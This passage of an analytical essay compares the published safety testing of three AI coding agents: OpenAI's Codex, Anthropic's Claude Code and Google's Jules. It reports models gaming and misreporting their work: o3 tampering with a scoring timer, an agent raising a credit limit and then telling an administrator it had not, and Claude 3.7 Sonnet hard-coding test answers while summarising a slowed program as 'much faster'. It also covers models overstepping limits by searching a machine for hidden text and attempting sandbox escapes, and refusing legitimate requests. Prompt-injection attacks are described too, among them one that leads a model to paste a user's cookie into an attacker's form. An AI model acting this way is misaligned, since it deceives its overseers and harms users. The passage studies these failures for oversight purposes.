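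The results of the AI research tests were similar. A version of o3 without refusal training scored 71% on SWE-bench Verified. The launch version reproduced 44% of a set of code changes made by OpenAI staff, and it scored 18% on PaperBench, which tests whether a model can replicate published AI research from scratch.

#### How strong is the inference?

There is a good case for reusing these results. codex-1 was a version of o3, and training on coding style is unlikely to teach a model much about growing viruses. o3 had also been tested with similar tools. In the hacking tests, it could run commands on a Linux computer stocked with attack software, and in the test on OpenAI's own code it edited files with command-line tools, much as Codex does. At launch, Codex had less access to the outside world than such an agent could have had. Repeating every expensive test for each small variation of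 a model would also slow down releases without necessarily making anyone safer.

The SWE-bench comparison, however, is weak support for such a broad conclusion. The benchmark is relevant to AI research, somewhat relevant to hacking and almost irrelevant to biology. Even for AI research it is limited evidence, since OpenAI had written in the o3 card that these tasks were much simpler than the work of a competent research assistant. The addendum gives no SWE-bench scores and refers readers to the launch post, where OpenAI explained that it had tested codex-1 at "medium" reasoning effort, the setting customers would get. That setting is sensible for describing a product, but a test of dangerous abilities should measure the most a model can do.

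OpenAI also compared codex-1 with "the original o3 model announced in December 2024". The safety results in the o3 system card come from checkpoints and launch candidates for the April 2025 release. The addendum doesn't explain how the December model relates to those versions.

The o3 card also warned that its capability results were a "lower bound", because further fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools) could reveal more capability than the tests had shown. codex-1 was o3 with further fine-tuning and different scaffolding. OpenAI may well have been right that neither made a large difference, but a similar SWE-bench score doesn't prove it.

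Models with similar scores can also behave differently. One of two equally scored models might delete a user's files while working, for example. According to the addendum, training raised codex-1's admissions of failure from 0.15 to 0.85, while OpenAI described the model's most advanced capabilities as substantially unchanged from o3's.

This matters because outside testers had found worrying behaviour in o3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, detected attempts at "reward hacking", or getting a good score without doing the task properly, in roughly 1% of o3's runs. On one task, making a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by changing the timer. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, described an agent that was told not to change a limit of 100 computing credits. The agent raised the limit to 500, then told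 an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo had strongly nudged the model to pursue its goal, so this test does not measure everyday behaviour.

OpenAI did not report repeating either test on codex-1, although it had found in early testing that Codex misreported its own work. The Preparedness thresholds measure what a model can do, so these findings wouldn't have changed the Safety Advisory Group's verdict. But they're at least as relevant as the biology results to someone deciding whether to trust a finished diff.

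### The same measures in later Codex models

OpenAI kept the prompt-injection test for two more rounds and then stopped reporting it. The false-completion score disappeared immediately.

| Model | Date | Injections ignored | Malware refused (expert set) | Correct admissions of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | May 2025 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | 0.98 | 1 | Not reported |
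| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 1 | 1 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) that network access and web search in local environments had given attackers more ways to reach GPT-5-Codex. The agent could therefore encounter far more hostile text than before, but the addendum's description of the test still mentions only attempts to stop the task and instructions of the "HACKED!" type. The score was 0.98 in both May and September, but it was less reassuring in September because the agent was more exposed.

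GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got a perfect score two months later. The introduction to the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum still mentions training against prompt injections, but the section on that training gives no injection score. OpenAI may have dropped the test because it could no longer measure progress. The company had retired two other injection tests for that reason by the time of GPT-6 Astra.

The same explanation doesn't work for false completion, where a score of 0.85 left plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it expected "continuous improvements in this area", but there were no published figures for the next four Codex models that readers could use to check.

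OpenAI later added a test of whether models avoid destructive actions, which the codex-1 addendum hadn't measured. The company had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they came across changes the user had made during the task. It trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI reported test scores of 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex and 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but gave none for codex-1. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which was the first to treat a model as High in cybersecurity, still used the test.

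In November 2026, none of the recent documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page had "Codex" in its title. Readers who want to follow the two measures further have to look at the company's general models, which are tested differently.

OpenAI now uses much harder injection attacks, generated by GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks hidden in outside content, such as files and web pages, succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate is higher than codex-1's 2% only because the attacks had improved. One of GPT-Red's techniques worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, a general model from the same generation as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored perfectly on the older Codex test.

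GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of the attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, an attacker who made fifty attempts would have about a 10% chance of at least one success against Astra, compared with 85% against Sol.

The Astra card also covers false completion, in a test called "Coding Deception" that looks for false claims about completed actions, checks, access to tools and work still running in the background. OpenAI found that Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning effort. In a simpler test, OpenAI gave each model a task that would normally need a search tool but made the tool unavailable, similar to the missing-file problem that codex-1 had trained on. Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty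 and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage it, so customers should see lower rates.

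## What did Anthropic's documents for Claude 3.7 Sonnet say about Claude Code?

OpenAI wrote a separate safety document for Codex, but Anthropic relied on the one for the model inside Claude Code. That document, the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, is 43 pages long and mentions Claude Code by name once, in Section 6. The section takes up less than a page and describes how the model sometimes cheated on software tests.

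The safety passage in Anthropic's launch post covers only the model. Anthropic wrote that it had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet extensively with outside experts. It referred readers to the system card for the tests required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, prompt injection when the model operates a computer, and the reliability of the model's written reasoning. The passage didn't mention the cheating, the finding most relevant to someone about to install Claude Code.

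### What the card covers

Nearly half of the card reports tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The rest covers refusals, child safety, political bias, computer use and the model's reasoning. Some of this applies to a coding agent. For example, Anthropic tested the model on harmful requests, including requests for help with cyberattacks, and its staff reviewed thousands of the model's answers.

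The card doesn't report how often the model deleted files it should have kept, ran a damaging command or exposed a password while working on someone's code. Anthropic also didn't report any tests of Claude Code's permission prompts, although they were the tool's main protection at launch.

There was a reasonable case for concentrating on the model. Anthropic also sold Claude 3.7 Sonnet through its own developer platform, Amazon and Google, and companies such as Cursor and Replit used it in their coding products. Findings about the model are useful to all of these companies' customers, whereas testing Claude Code's prompts would help only Claude Code users. But only Anthropic could test Claude Code before its release, and outside developers had to run the preview without knowing whether Anthropic had done so.

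### Cheating on tests

Section 6 is about special-casing, which means writing code that returns the answers a test expects without solving the general problem. For example, a programmer might ask for a function that calculates delivery charges, with tests that check the prices of three parcels. A special-cased function would recognise those parcels and return the expected prices, so it would pass every test but charge most customers the wrong amount.

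Anthropic found that "in agentic coding environments like Claude Code", Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally wrote special cases for tests it couldn't pass, or changed the tests to match what its code produced. It did this after repeated failures, usually having first tried several general solutions, run the tests and debugged the failures. This was most likely when the model struggled to find a complete solution, when the tests made conflicting demands, or when unusual inputs didn't fit a general rule.

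The model often added a code comment identifying the special case. A person reading the diff could therefore spot many of these shortcuts, but someone who only checked that the tests passed would miss them.

Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It didn't describe the rewards it had used, but the model was probably rewarded for passing tests. A hard-coded answer would then earn as much reward as a real solution, and on a difficult problem it is much easier to write.

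#### Why users missed it

People who tried the model before launch did not notice the special-casing. Anthropic explained that it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after the model had failed several times at a certain kind of programming task.

Automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, found the pattern in transcripts of the model's training. Classifiers can process far more transcripts than people can, but a broad sample of conversations can miss reward hacking if it contains few long, frustrating coding tasks. When Anthropic used classifiers to check the model's reasoning in 9,833 varied conversations, they found no reward hacking.

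The model's reasoning may not be a dependable warning either. In another experiment, Anthropic asked the model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and selected the cases in which the hint changed its answer. One type of hint was grading code that gave away the answer, and the model never acknowledged using it in either of the two sets of questions. These weren't programming tasks, and the comments the model left in its code suggest that it was more open when programming. Still, a developer who watched the reasoning for signs of cheating could easily have missed some.

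#### A sevenfold speed-up, then a hack

The card's best example of special-casing is in a later chapter, among the tests of AI research ability. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a program for training an AI model, which took about 20 seconds per iteration, and asked it to make the program run faster on particular hardware. The model measured the program's speed, looked for bottlenecks, changed how it used memory and spread the work across several processor cores. The program became seven times faster and still passed every test. The human reference solution was about four times faster than the original.

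The model kept making changes, and the program then failed the tests that checked its gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts a model. Instead of going back to the fast version that worked, the model added code that recognised the test from the size of its input and replaced the wrong gradients with the expected values.

The tests passed again, but the program now took about 82.5 seconds per iteration, roughly four times as long as before the model's changes. The model's closing summary mentioned "some hacks" but still described the program as "much faster".

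A user who trusted the summary and the test results would have accepted a program that was slower than the original and calculated some gradients wrongly. They might also have lost the sevenfold improvement, unless someone had committed that version. The run shows that a capable model can do excellent work and then ruin it in the same session, with test results that look equally good at both points. Because this is a single run that Anthropic chose for being interesting, it doesn't show how often such things happened.

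Anthropic's hacking tests produced a milder case. The model was supposed to break into a program on a server and retrieve hidden text. When it had trouble connecting, it searched the whole local machine and found the text in a file. It disclosed this, and the shortcut did no harm in a test environment. On a developer's computer, a similar search could turn up passwords and keys unrelated to the task.

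#### A partial fix

Anthropic changed the model's training before launch and reported that this "significantly reduced" special-casing in typical use. It called the fix partial and gave no rates from before or after, so developers couldn't tell how often to expect the problem. By contrast, OpenAI published both scores for the comparable fault in codex-1.

For cases where the problem persisted, Anthropic advised developers to tell the model explicitly to write general solutions. It also suggested monitoring for three warning signs:

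- many rounds of editing and testing on a single file
- comments that mention particular tests
- unexpected changes to test files

All three are easy to check automatically, but none is conclusive. A hard bug can take many legitimate attempts, and updating the tests is often part of the job. Looking for comments works only when the model writes one saying it took a shortcut. Hiding a few tests from the agent would be more reliable, because it can't hard-code answers to tests it hasn't seen.

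The advice seems meant for companies building their own coding products, since it refers to system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives the model in its product. Anthropic didn't state whether Claude Code used these measures. A user could add a similar instruction to the project's CLAUDE.md file, but would first have to learn about the problem from page 22 of the card.

### What the autonomy tests measured

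The card also has a chapter on autonomy, but it deals with faster AI research rather than agents like Claude Code. Anthropic was concerned that AI could speed up this research so much that people would struggle to track and control the risks. A model would reach the capability threshold if it could take over an entry-level Anthropic researcher's whole job, or greatly speed up the development of more powerful models in some other way.

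Testing a researcher's whole job directly would be hard, so Anthropic tested whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that can't complete them can't replace a researcher whose job is full of such tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that a model could pass these tests and still be unable to do the job.

| Test | Task | Level Anthropic set | Result |
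|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, hard subset | Fix 42 real bugs, each estimated to need more than an hour of an engineer's time | More than 50% fixed | 9.65 of 42 on average (23%) |
| METR data deduplication | Write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate entries from a file | 20% of trials scoring at least 80% | 4 of 30 trials (13%) |
| RE-Bench, four tasks | Solve research engineering problems | No pass mark given; a score of 1 matches a human expert | 0.24 |

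The SWE-bench result was clearly below Anthropic's threshold. The subset also included tasks that take an engineer one to two hours, so it was easier than the two-to-eight-hour work Anthropic wanted to rule out, and failing it is stronger evidence that the model couldn't do that work.

The deduplication result was much closer to the threshold, as Anthropic noted. Two more successful trials would have brought the model to 20%. With only 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 4% to 31%, so this test alone couldn't show that the rate was below the threshold. However, the model's median score was 70.2%, only slightly above the 67% or so that a program would have scored by returning the file unchanged.

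RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks from METR, the nonprofit that also tested o3. On Anthropic's scale, 0 matched the starting solution given to the model, and 1 matched an expert's solution. The model therefore got about a quarter of the way from the starting solution's score to the expert's. Anthropic had modified the tasks and cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's.

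Together, these results support Anthropic's conclusion that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do a junior researcher's job. They're much less useful to a developer who wants to know whether Claude Code might damage a repository. A researcher's job requires hours of competent work on many different problems, and a model far too weak for that can still delete the wrong folder with one command.

Failure in the autonomy tests was reassuring because it showed the limits of what the model could do, but a low score may be a bad sign for the developer. Repeated failure led the model to special-case, and a model that can't fix three-quarters of the hard bugs it receives will often be in the situation where Anthropic found this kind of cheating most likely.

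### Prompt injection on a screen and in a terminal

Anthropic tested prompt injection but reported the results in its chapter on computer use. In computer use, the model looks at images of a screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, whereas Claude Code reads text and runs commands.

The test had 176 tasks in settings including coding, web browsing and email. Each task exposed the model to an attack, and the model failed if it fell for the attack. In one example, the user asked the model to look at a website and describe its recommendations. The model followed instructions on the site to open a page containing the user's private cookie, a small file that can keep a person logged in to a website, and to paste the contents into a form belonging to the attacker.

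Anthropic's two main defences were training the model to avoid such attacks and running classifiers that could stop it in the middle of a task if they detected one. With its defences in place, Anthropic prevented 88% of the attacks, compared with 74% without any, so the number that succeeded fell from about 46 to 21. The false positive rate was 0.5%.

The 88% score isn't comparable with the 98% that OpenAI reported for codex-1, because Anthropic deliberately made its attacks very difficult and included many that didn't yet occur in practice, while the examples in OpenAI's addendum were simpler. A 12% failure rate is still high for an agent that reads a lot of untrusted text. If attacks were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts.

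Some of this probably applies to Claude Code too, because the same model ran in both settings, with whatever it had learned in training about ignoring hidden instructions. The test also included coding tasks, not just pop-ups and web pages.

The rates themselves can't be applied to Claude Code, because Anthropic didn't give a separate score for the coding tasks or state whether the classifiers that stopped attacks in computer use were also running in Claude Code. The test also didn't include Claude Code's permission prompts or its ban on certain web commands, which might have stopped an attack that had worked on the model.

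It isn't even possible to guess whether the terminal was safer than the screen, because the results in a model report on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) conflict. On one benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts against the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 0.2% of the time in coding and 24.4% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen. In a separate test on the older Haiku 4.5, an automated attacker trained against Claude models succeeded in 58% of its attempts in coding and 19% in computer use. The answer seems to depend on the model and the attacker, so a terminal agent needs its own test.

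### The ASL-2 decision

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 is the next level up.

The Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities, wrote a report on the model. The Alignment Stress Testing team then criticised the report, and the two teams went through several rounds of revision because the first results were hard to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision.

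Anthropic tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from different points in its development and gave decision-makers the highest score any version achieved, as a precaution. Some versions had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so refusals couldn't hide what the model could do. OpenAI published no such tests for codex-1.

The most worrying results were in biology. In one trial, participants had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants from an outside company scored an average of 24% with ordinary internet access and 50% with help from a version of the model. Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. Anthropic had set an average of 80% as a sign of ASL-3 abilities. Every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In a virology test, the model scored 69.7%, between the 50% threshold for ruling out ASL-3 and the 80% threshold for indicating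 it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking ability was more limited. In exercises where it could use a command line, Python and a code editor, it solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, with up to 30 attempts on most of them. It also stole all the target data in two of three simulated company networks, but only with special software that handled the technical details of the attack. Anthropic did not treat this as a sign of immediate danger, because the software did not work outside the simulations.

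Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. It also wrote of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and it sped up work on classifiers and monitoring. Together, these statements suggest that the margin was not large, at least in biology.

The decision applied to the model wherever customers used it, including in Claude Code. When Anthropic explained how it made the decision, it didn't discuss what the model could access from a developer's terminal.

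#### Outside testing

Under voluntary agreements, two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic used their analysis in its decision and sent its report on the model's abilities to both institutes and METR for feedback.

The card covers this testing in one paragraph and gives none of the institutes' results. Readers can't tell how long the institutes had, which versions they tested or whether they disagreed with Anthropic. OpenAI was more open in the o3 system card, which included outside testers' findings. Anthropic did publish some findings from other outside testers. For instance, biology experts from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found that it still made critical errors.

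### When Anthropic began testing Claude Code by name

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025 as the preview was ending, was the first to include a test named after Claude Code. The name, "Claude Code Impossible Tasks", suggests tasks with no honest solution, which would push the model towards the kind of cheating that Anthropic had found in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

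Anthropic's original figures for this test, its first results on Claude Code, were wrong and went uncorrected for more than two months. Anthropic published the correct figures on 5 August, in an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, and corrected the May card on 2 September.

Anthropic's coverage grew over the following year. Its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on malicious use of Claude Code and another on prompt injection in coding. Anthropic kept the section on malicious use in its February 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the later card for Claude Opus 4.8 has both sections.

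By then, Anthropic was also using Claude Code in its testing. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6, through Claude Code, to debug the systems that evaluated Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results, partly because time was short. This gave the model some influence over its own assessment, which is uncomfortable when one of the faults under investigation is a tendency to tamper with tests.

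Results from the product tests sometimes differed from those of the broader ones. Anthropic reported better agentic safety overall for Claude Sonnet 5 than for Sonnet 4.6, especially against prompt injection, but called the results in Claude Code "more mixed". Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests there much more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

#### The newest figures

The most detailed recent results are for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026. Anthropic gave the model 61 harmful requests in Claude Code, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive requests that its rules allow, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It ran each request ten times.

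| Model | Harmful requests refused in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% |

Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of the permitted requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. Both figures, which OpenAI didn't give for codex-1, show that the newer model didn't improve simply by refusing more of everything.

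Haiku 5.5 still didn't refuse in about 96 of its 610 harmful runs, and the more capable Opus 5.5 did slightly worse. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it builds into its products, so Claude Code's customers may see higher refusal rates, and even a test that mentions Claude Code in its description doesn't fully measure the product.

Resistance to prompt injection in coding has improved much more. The automated attacker that succeeded in 58% of its coding attempts against Haiku 4.5 succeeded in fewer than 1 in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5.

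Anthropic is still dealing with the problem from Section 6. During some training exercises, its recent models hid changes to their code from the system that graded them. To test whether a model would admit this, Anthropic showed it records of such sessions and asked for a summary of the work. The request didn't mention the hidden changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, mentioned them 96.2% of the time. Anthropic also checks how often a model finds an existing answer to a programming task, for example in a newer version of the same software, and uses it without telling the user. Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than Sonnet 5, though the summary of the results gives no rates.

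Anthropic now tests for some of the other behaviour it left out of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. In scenarios designed to tempt Claude Opus 5.5 into breaking out of a sandbox, the model tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all these attempts low in severity because the model only read information and clearly reported what it had done.

The newest card accompanied Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card, lists sections on prompt injection, impossible tasks and sandbox escapes. Another covers whether the model would publish harmful content to public package registries, the online libraries from which programmers and coding agents download other people's code.

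## What did Google publish about the risks of Jules?

Google doesn't appear to have published a system card or any other safety report for Jules. It may well have assessed the agent internally, but users had no results to read. Google did publish product pages, which contained both promises and advice, and safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Jules used during its beta.

### What the announcements promised

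In Google's December 2024 post announcing Jules, Basu Mallick and Korevec listed "full developer control" among the agent's benefits. Users could review its plans, ask for adjustments and decide whether to merge its code. The post didn't discuss what might go wrong, which is easier to excuse while only selected testers had access.

By May 2025 anyone could use Jules. In the launch post, Korevec added promises that Jules was "private by default", didn't train on users' private code, and kept their data in its virtual machine. But the post didn't cover what the agent might do by mistake or under an attacker's influence, and it didn't mention a safety report.

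In the August post on the end of the beta, Google wrote about subscription tiers, new features and "hundreds of bugs" it had fixed, but did not say whether any of them affected security. Two days later it added a "critic agent", which reviewed every change Jules proposed before the task finished. According to Google's changelog, the critic looked for subtle bugs, missed edge cases and inefficient code, and was supposed to make the result more secure. It could have caught some of the mistakes a hurried user would miss, but Google gave no figures for how many it caught.

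### What Google enforced and what it left to users

Google discusses the risks of Jules most directly in the FAQ, at least in the July 2026 version. The FAQ tells users "You are responsible for the code you run" and then gives several pieces of advice. Some of the other protections worked automatically.

| Protection | Who had to act | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A new virtual machine for each task | Google | The machine had internet access |
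| No training on private repositories | Google | The promise didn't extend to public ones |
| Access limited to chosen repositories | The user chose, then the GitHub settings applied | The user could choose all of them |
| Changes delivered on a separate branch | Jules created it, the user merged it | A bad change could pass review |
| Review of the plan | The user | Jules went ahead if the user didn't respond |
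| Keeping keys and passwords out of the repository | The user | The source code itself could still leak |
| Caution with packages and commands | The user | Jules installed and ran many of them itself |

Google told users to be careful with third-party packages and shell commands that could compromise their systems or data. The advice about packages was hard to follow because Jules was designed to install packages and run commands while the user did something else. A user who first saw a new package in the finished diff could still keep it out of the project, but Jules might already have installed it in the virtual machine.

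The FAQ also comes close to warning about prompt injection without using the term. It recommends careful review of anything that might be unsafe to run, "including non-code components", and notes that Jules works on both code and non-code files. A security engineer would probably understand that a documentation page could contain hidden instructions, but other users might not see why it needs a safety review.

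### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, about two months before the Jules beta, without a model card (Google's term for what OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card). According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, which retells a TechCrunch article, Google said it left out the card because the release was "experimental". *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Best of AI's summary of the same article, adds that Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't have one either. Google had announced Jules as an agent that would use Gemini 2.0.

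Critics thought the missing card broke promises that Google had made to governments, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) listed three sets of them in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety tests and significant limitations, on major public releases more powerful than existing models. It accepted a similar G7 code that October. In Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in them. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

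The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, three weeks after the model's release. It mostly contains benchmark scores and a short comparison with an older model on content safety. Google said it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, but gave no results and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". The main safety limitations it named were that the model refused too often and could sound "preachy".

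Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called this documentation "meager". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he thought Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model left preview. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments, and that it would publish a fuller report once per model family.

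Bankston worried that this schedule would leave out versions of a model tuned for particular jobs, such as coding, which can behave quite differently from the original. OpenAI published a separate document for its tuned model, codex-1. Google said only that Jules used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it's unclear whether Bankston's concern applies to Jules.

Other critics objected to the missing results. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. Google's benchmarks suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than those models, but outsiders had no way to tell whether it was also more dangerous. In Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Thomas Woodside noted that Google had last reported on dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for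 a model announced that February.

OpenAI also published late. Nolan and Kahn noted that it had released the system card for Deep Research weeks after the product, and OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1.

By 9 May, at least 11 days before it opened Jules to everyone, Google had expanded the card to 17 pages and added the missing framework results. The criticism of the timing is strong for the model's release in March, but much weaker for the Jules beta. The longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in late June, while Jules was still in beta.

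In August, after Jules left beta, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) that Google DeepMind again said it was meeting its commitments, and that it named the UK AI Security Institute as one of the outside testers of Gemini 2.5, which it had not done when asked in April.

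The lawmakers also asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. Under that definition, an "experimental" or "preview" label would no longer be a reason to delay a safety report. But the request concerned models, so Google could have accepted it in full without publishing anything about Jules.

### The framework results

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google also sets lower alert thresholds to give itself time to prepare. The May card covers weapons, hacking, AI research and a model's ability to undermine human control. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't reached a critical level in any of these areas.

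That conclusion partly answers Transformer's question about weapons. Google found that the model gave detailed and accurate technical information but didn't consistently help a user through the hardest stages.

Of the risks Google assessed, hacking came closest to a level of concern. Google tested for this with capture-the-flag exercises and a newer benchmark that covers more of the skills a real attack requires, such as research, building tools and staying hidden. The tasks range in difficulty from the level of a college student to that of an experienced professional.

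| Test and model version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag, March version | 75 of 76 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Newer benchmark, March version | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| Newer benchmark, May version | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

These scores passed the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift Level 1". A model reaches the critical level itself if it can help attackers cut the cost of a major cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a revised model might get there within months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on protections. Google didn't publish the score that triggers the alert, whereas Anthropic had published several of the scores it used as warning levels for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

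Google repeated only some of the hacking tests on the May version. For the other three areas, it relied on the March results because the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds in those areas and Google assumes that capabilities grow fairly gradually between tests. OpenAI made a similar argument when it reused o3's results for codex-1. Google's argument is somewhat stronger because it ran new tests in the area where the model was closest to the limit.

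The card's results on AI research are confusing. Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, the METR test that Anthropic had also used. The summary table gives an average score of 0.73, measured against a good human-written solution, but the text says the model averaged roughly 10–30% of human expert performance. Google had recalculated the table's figure using METR's method, so the text may be left over from an earlier version.

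The discrepancy matters because Google had no dedicated test for whether the model could greatly speed up AI development. It answered "likely no" because the model had done poorly on RE-Bench compared with experts, and that argument is weaker if 0.73 is correct. Anthropic's much lower score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't show which figure is right, because the two companies ran different versions of the test.

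Google left out the other two RE-Bench tasks and five hacking exercises because they needed internet access, which it didn't allow in these tests "for security reasons". Jules had internet access throughout its work. The two decisions are consistent, since fixing a customer's code is much safer than practising attacks, but the tests didn't measure what the model could do with internet access.

In another test, the model had to change its configuration to give itself access to more tools, and it succeeded in 46% of 50 trials. The test measured ability, so it doesn't show that Jules would try this unprompted. The result suggests that settings the agent can edit are a poor way to restrict it. This was one of 11 tests of how well the model understood and could change its own situation, and the model never succeeded in 8 of them.

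### How much of OpenAI's list did Google cover?

OpenAI's addendum covered harmful requests, coding mistakes, false claims of completion and prompt injection. Google published nothing on how Jules performed in any of these areas, though its documents for the model behind Jules partly cover some of them.

Google tested how often the model broke its content rules when given harmful requests, and reported a change of −8.6% from Gemini 1.5 Pro on text, where a decrease is an improvement. Google didn't publish the underlying rate or a separate figure for malware. The hacking results don't provide either figure, because they measure the model's abilities rather than its refusals.

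Neither company published a score for insecure code. Google reported 63.2% on SWE-bench Verified for the May version, again using a setup that chose among several attempts.

The model card reports no test like OpenAI's of whether codex-1 admitted failure. Google looked for cheating in a sample of its framework runs and found no obvious cases. According to the FAQ, Jules retries a failed task and, if it keeps failing, marks the task as failed and notifies the user. This helps only when Jules recognises the failure. In June 2025, Google announced that it had "significantly reduced punting", which presumably means that Jules handed fewer tasks back unfinished. This is an improvement if Jules was giving up too early, but it could also push an agent to present weak work as finished. Google published no figures showing which happened.

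Prompt injection is probably the risk of Jules that Google's published model tests come closest to covering. The technical report on Gemini 2.5 appears to include tests in which hidden instructions reached the model through outside content. Those tests would be evidence of how well the model resists such instructions, but they can't show how Jules would respond to one hidden in a repository while it had a command line and an open internet connection.

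### What newer documents add

Google DeepMind now publishes separate safety reports alongside its model cards, and its *Frontier safety* page lists three revisions of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), the latest from April 2026. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* considers how far the model could reduce the cost of a major cyberattack "if integrated into an AI system". That is a more realistic question for a model that customers use inside agents, but it concerns attackers who deliberately build such a system, not accidents in a product like Jules.

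In May 2025, Google had prepared for a jump in hacking ability, which took longer to arrive than it feared. According to ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, also passed the alert threshold but still hadn't reached the critical level.

The newer Jules pages are mainly about features. *New ways to build with Jules, our AI coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) introduced a command-line tool and a way for developers to connect Jules to their own systems. The July 2026 FAQ, from three months before Google announced the closure, doesn't refer users to a safety report.

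As part of closing Jules, Google let users download their setup scripts, environment variables, code changes and full activity logs, according to 24 Канал's *Google закриває AI-агента Jules менш ніж за два роки після запуску* (2026). A company could use those logs to check what Jules had done in its own repositories, but only Google could count how often Jules had gone wrong across all users.

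## How did network access and approval rules change after launch?

Codex's network block was the firmest protection in any of the three agents. OpenAI made it optional on 3 June 2025, 18 days after launch, by letting users give Codex internet access while the model worked. On the same day, OpenAI opened Codex to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan.

### Codex: internet access becomes an option

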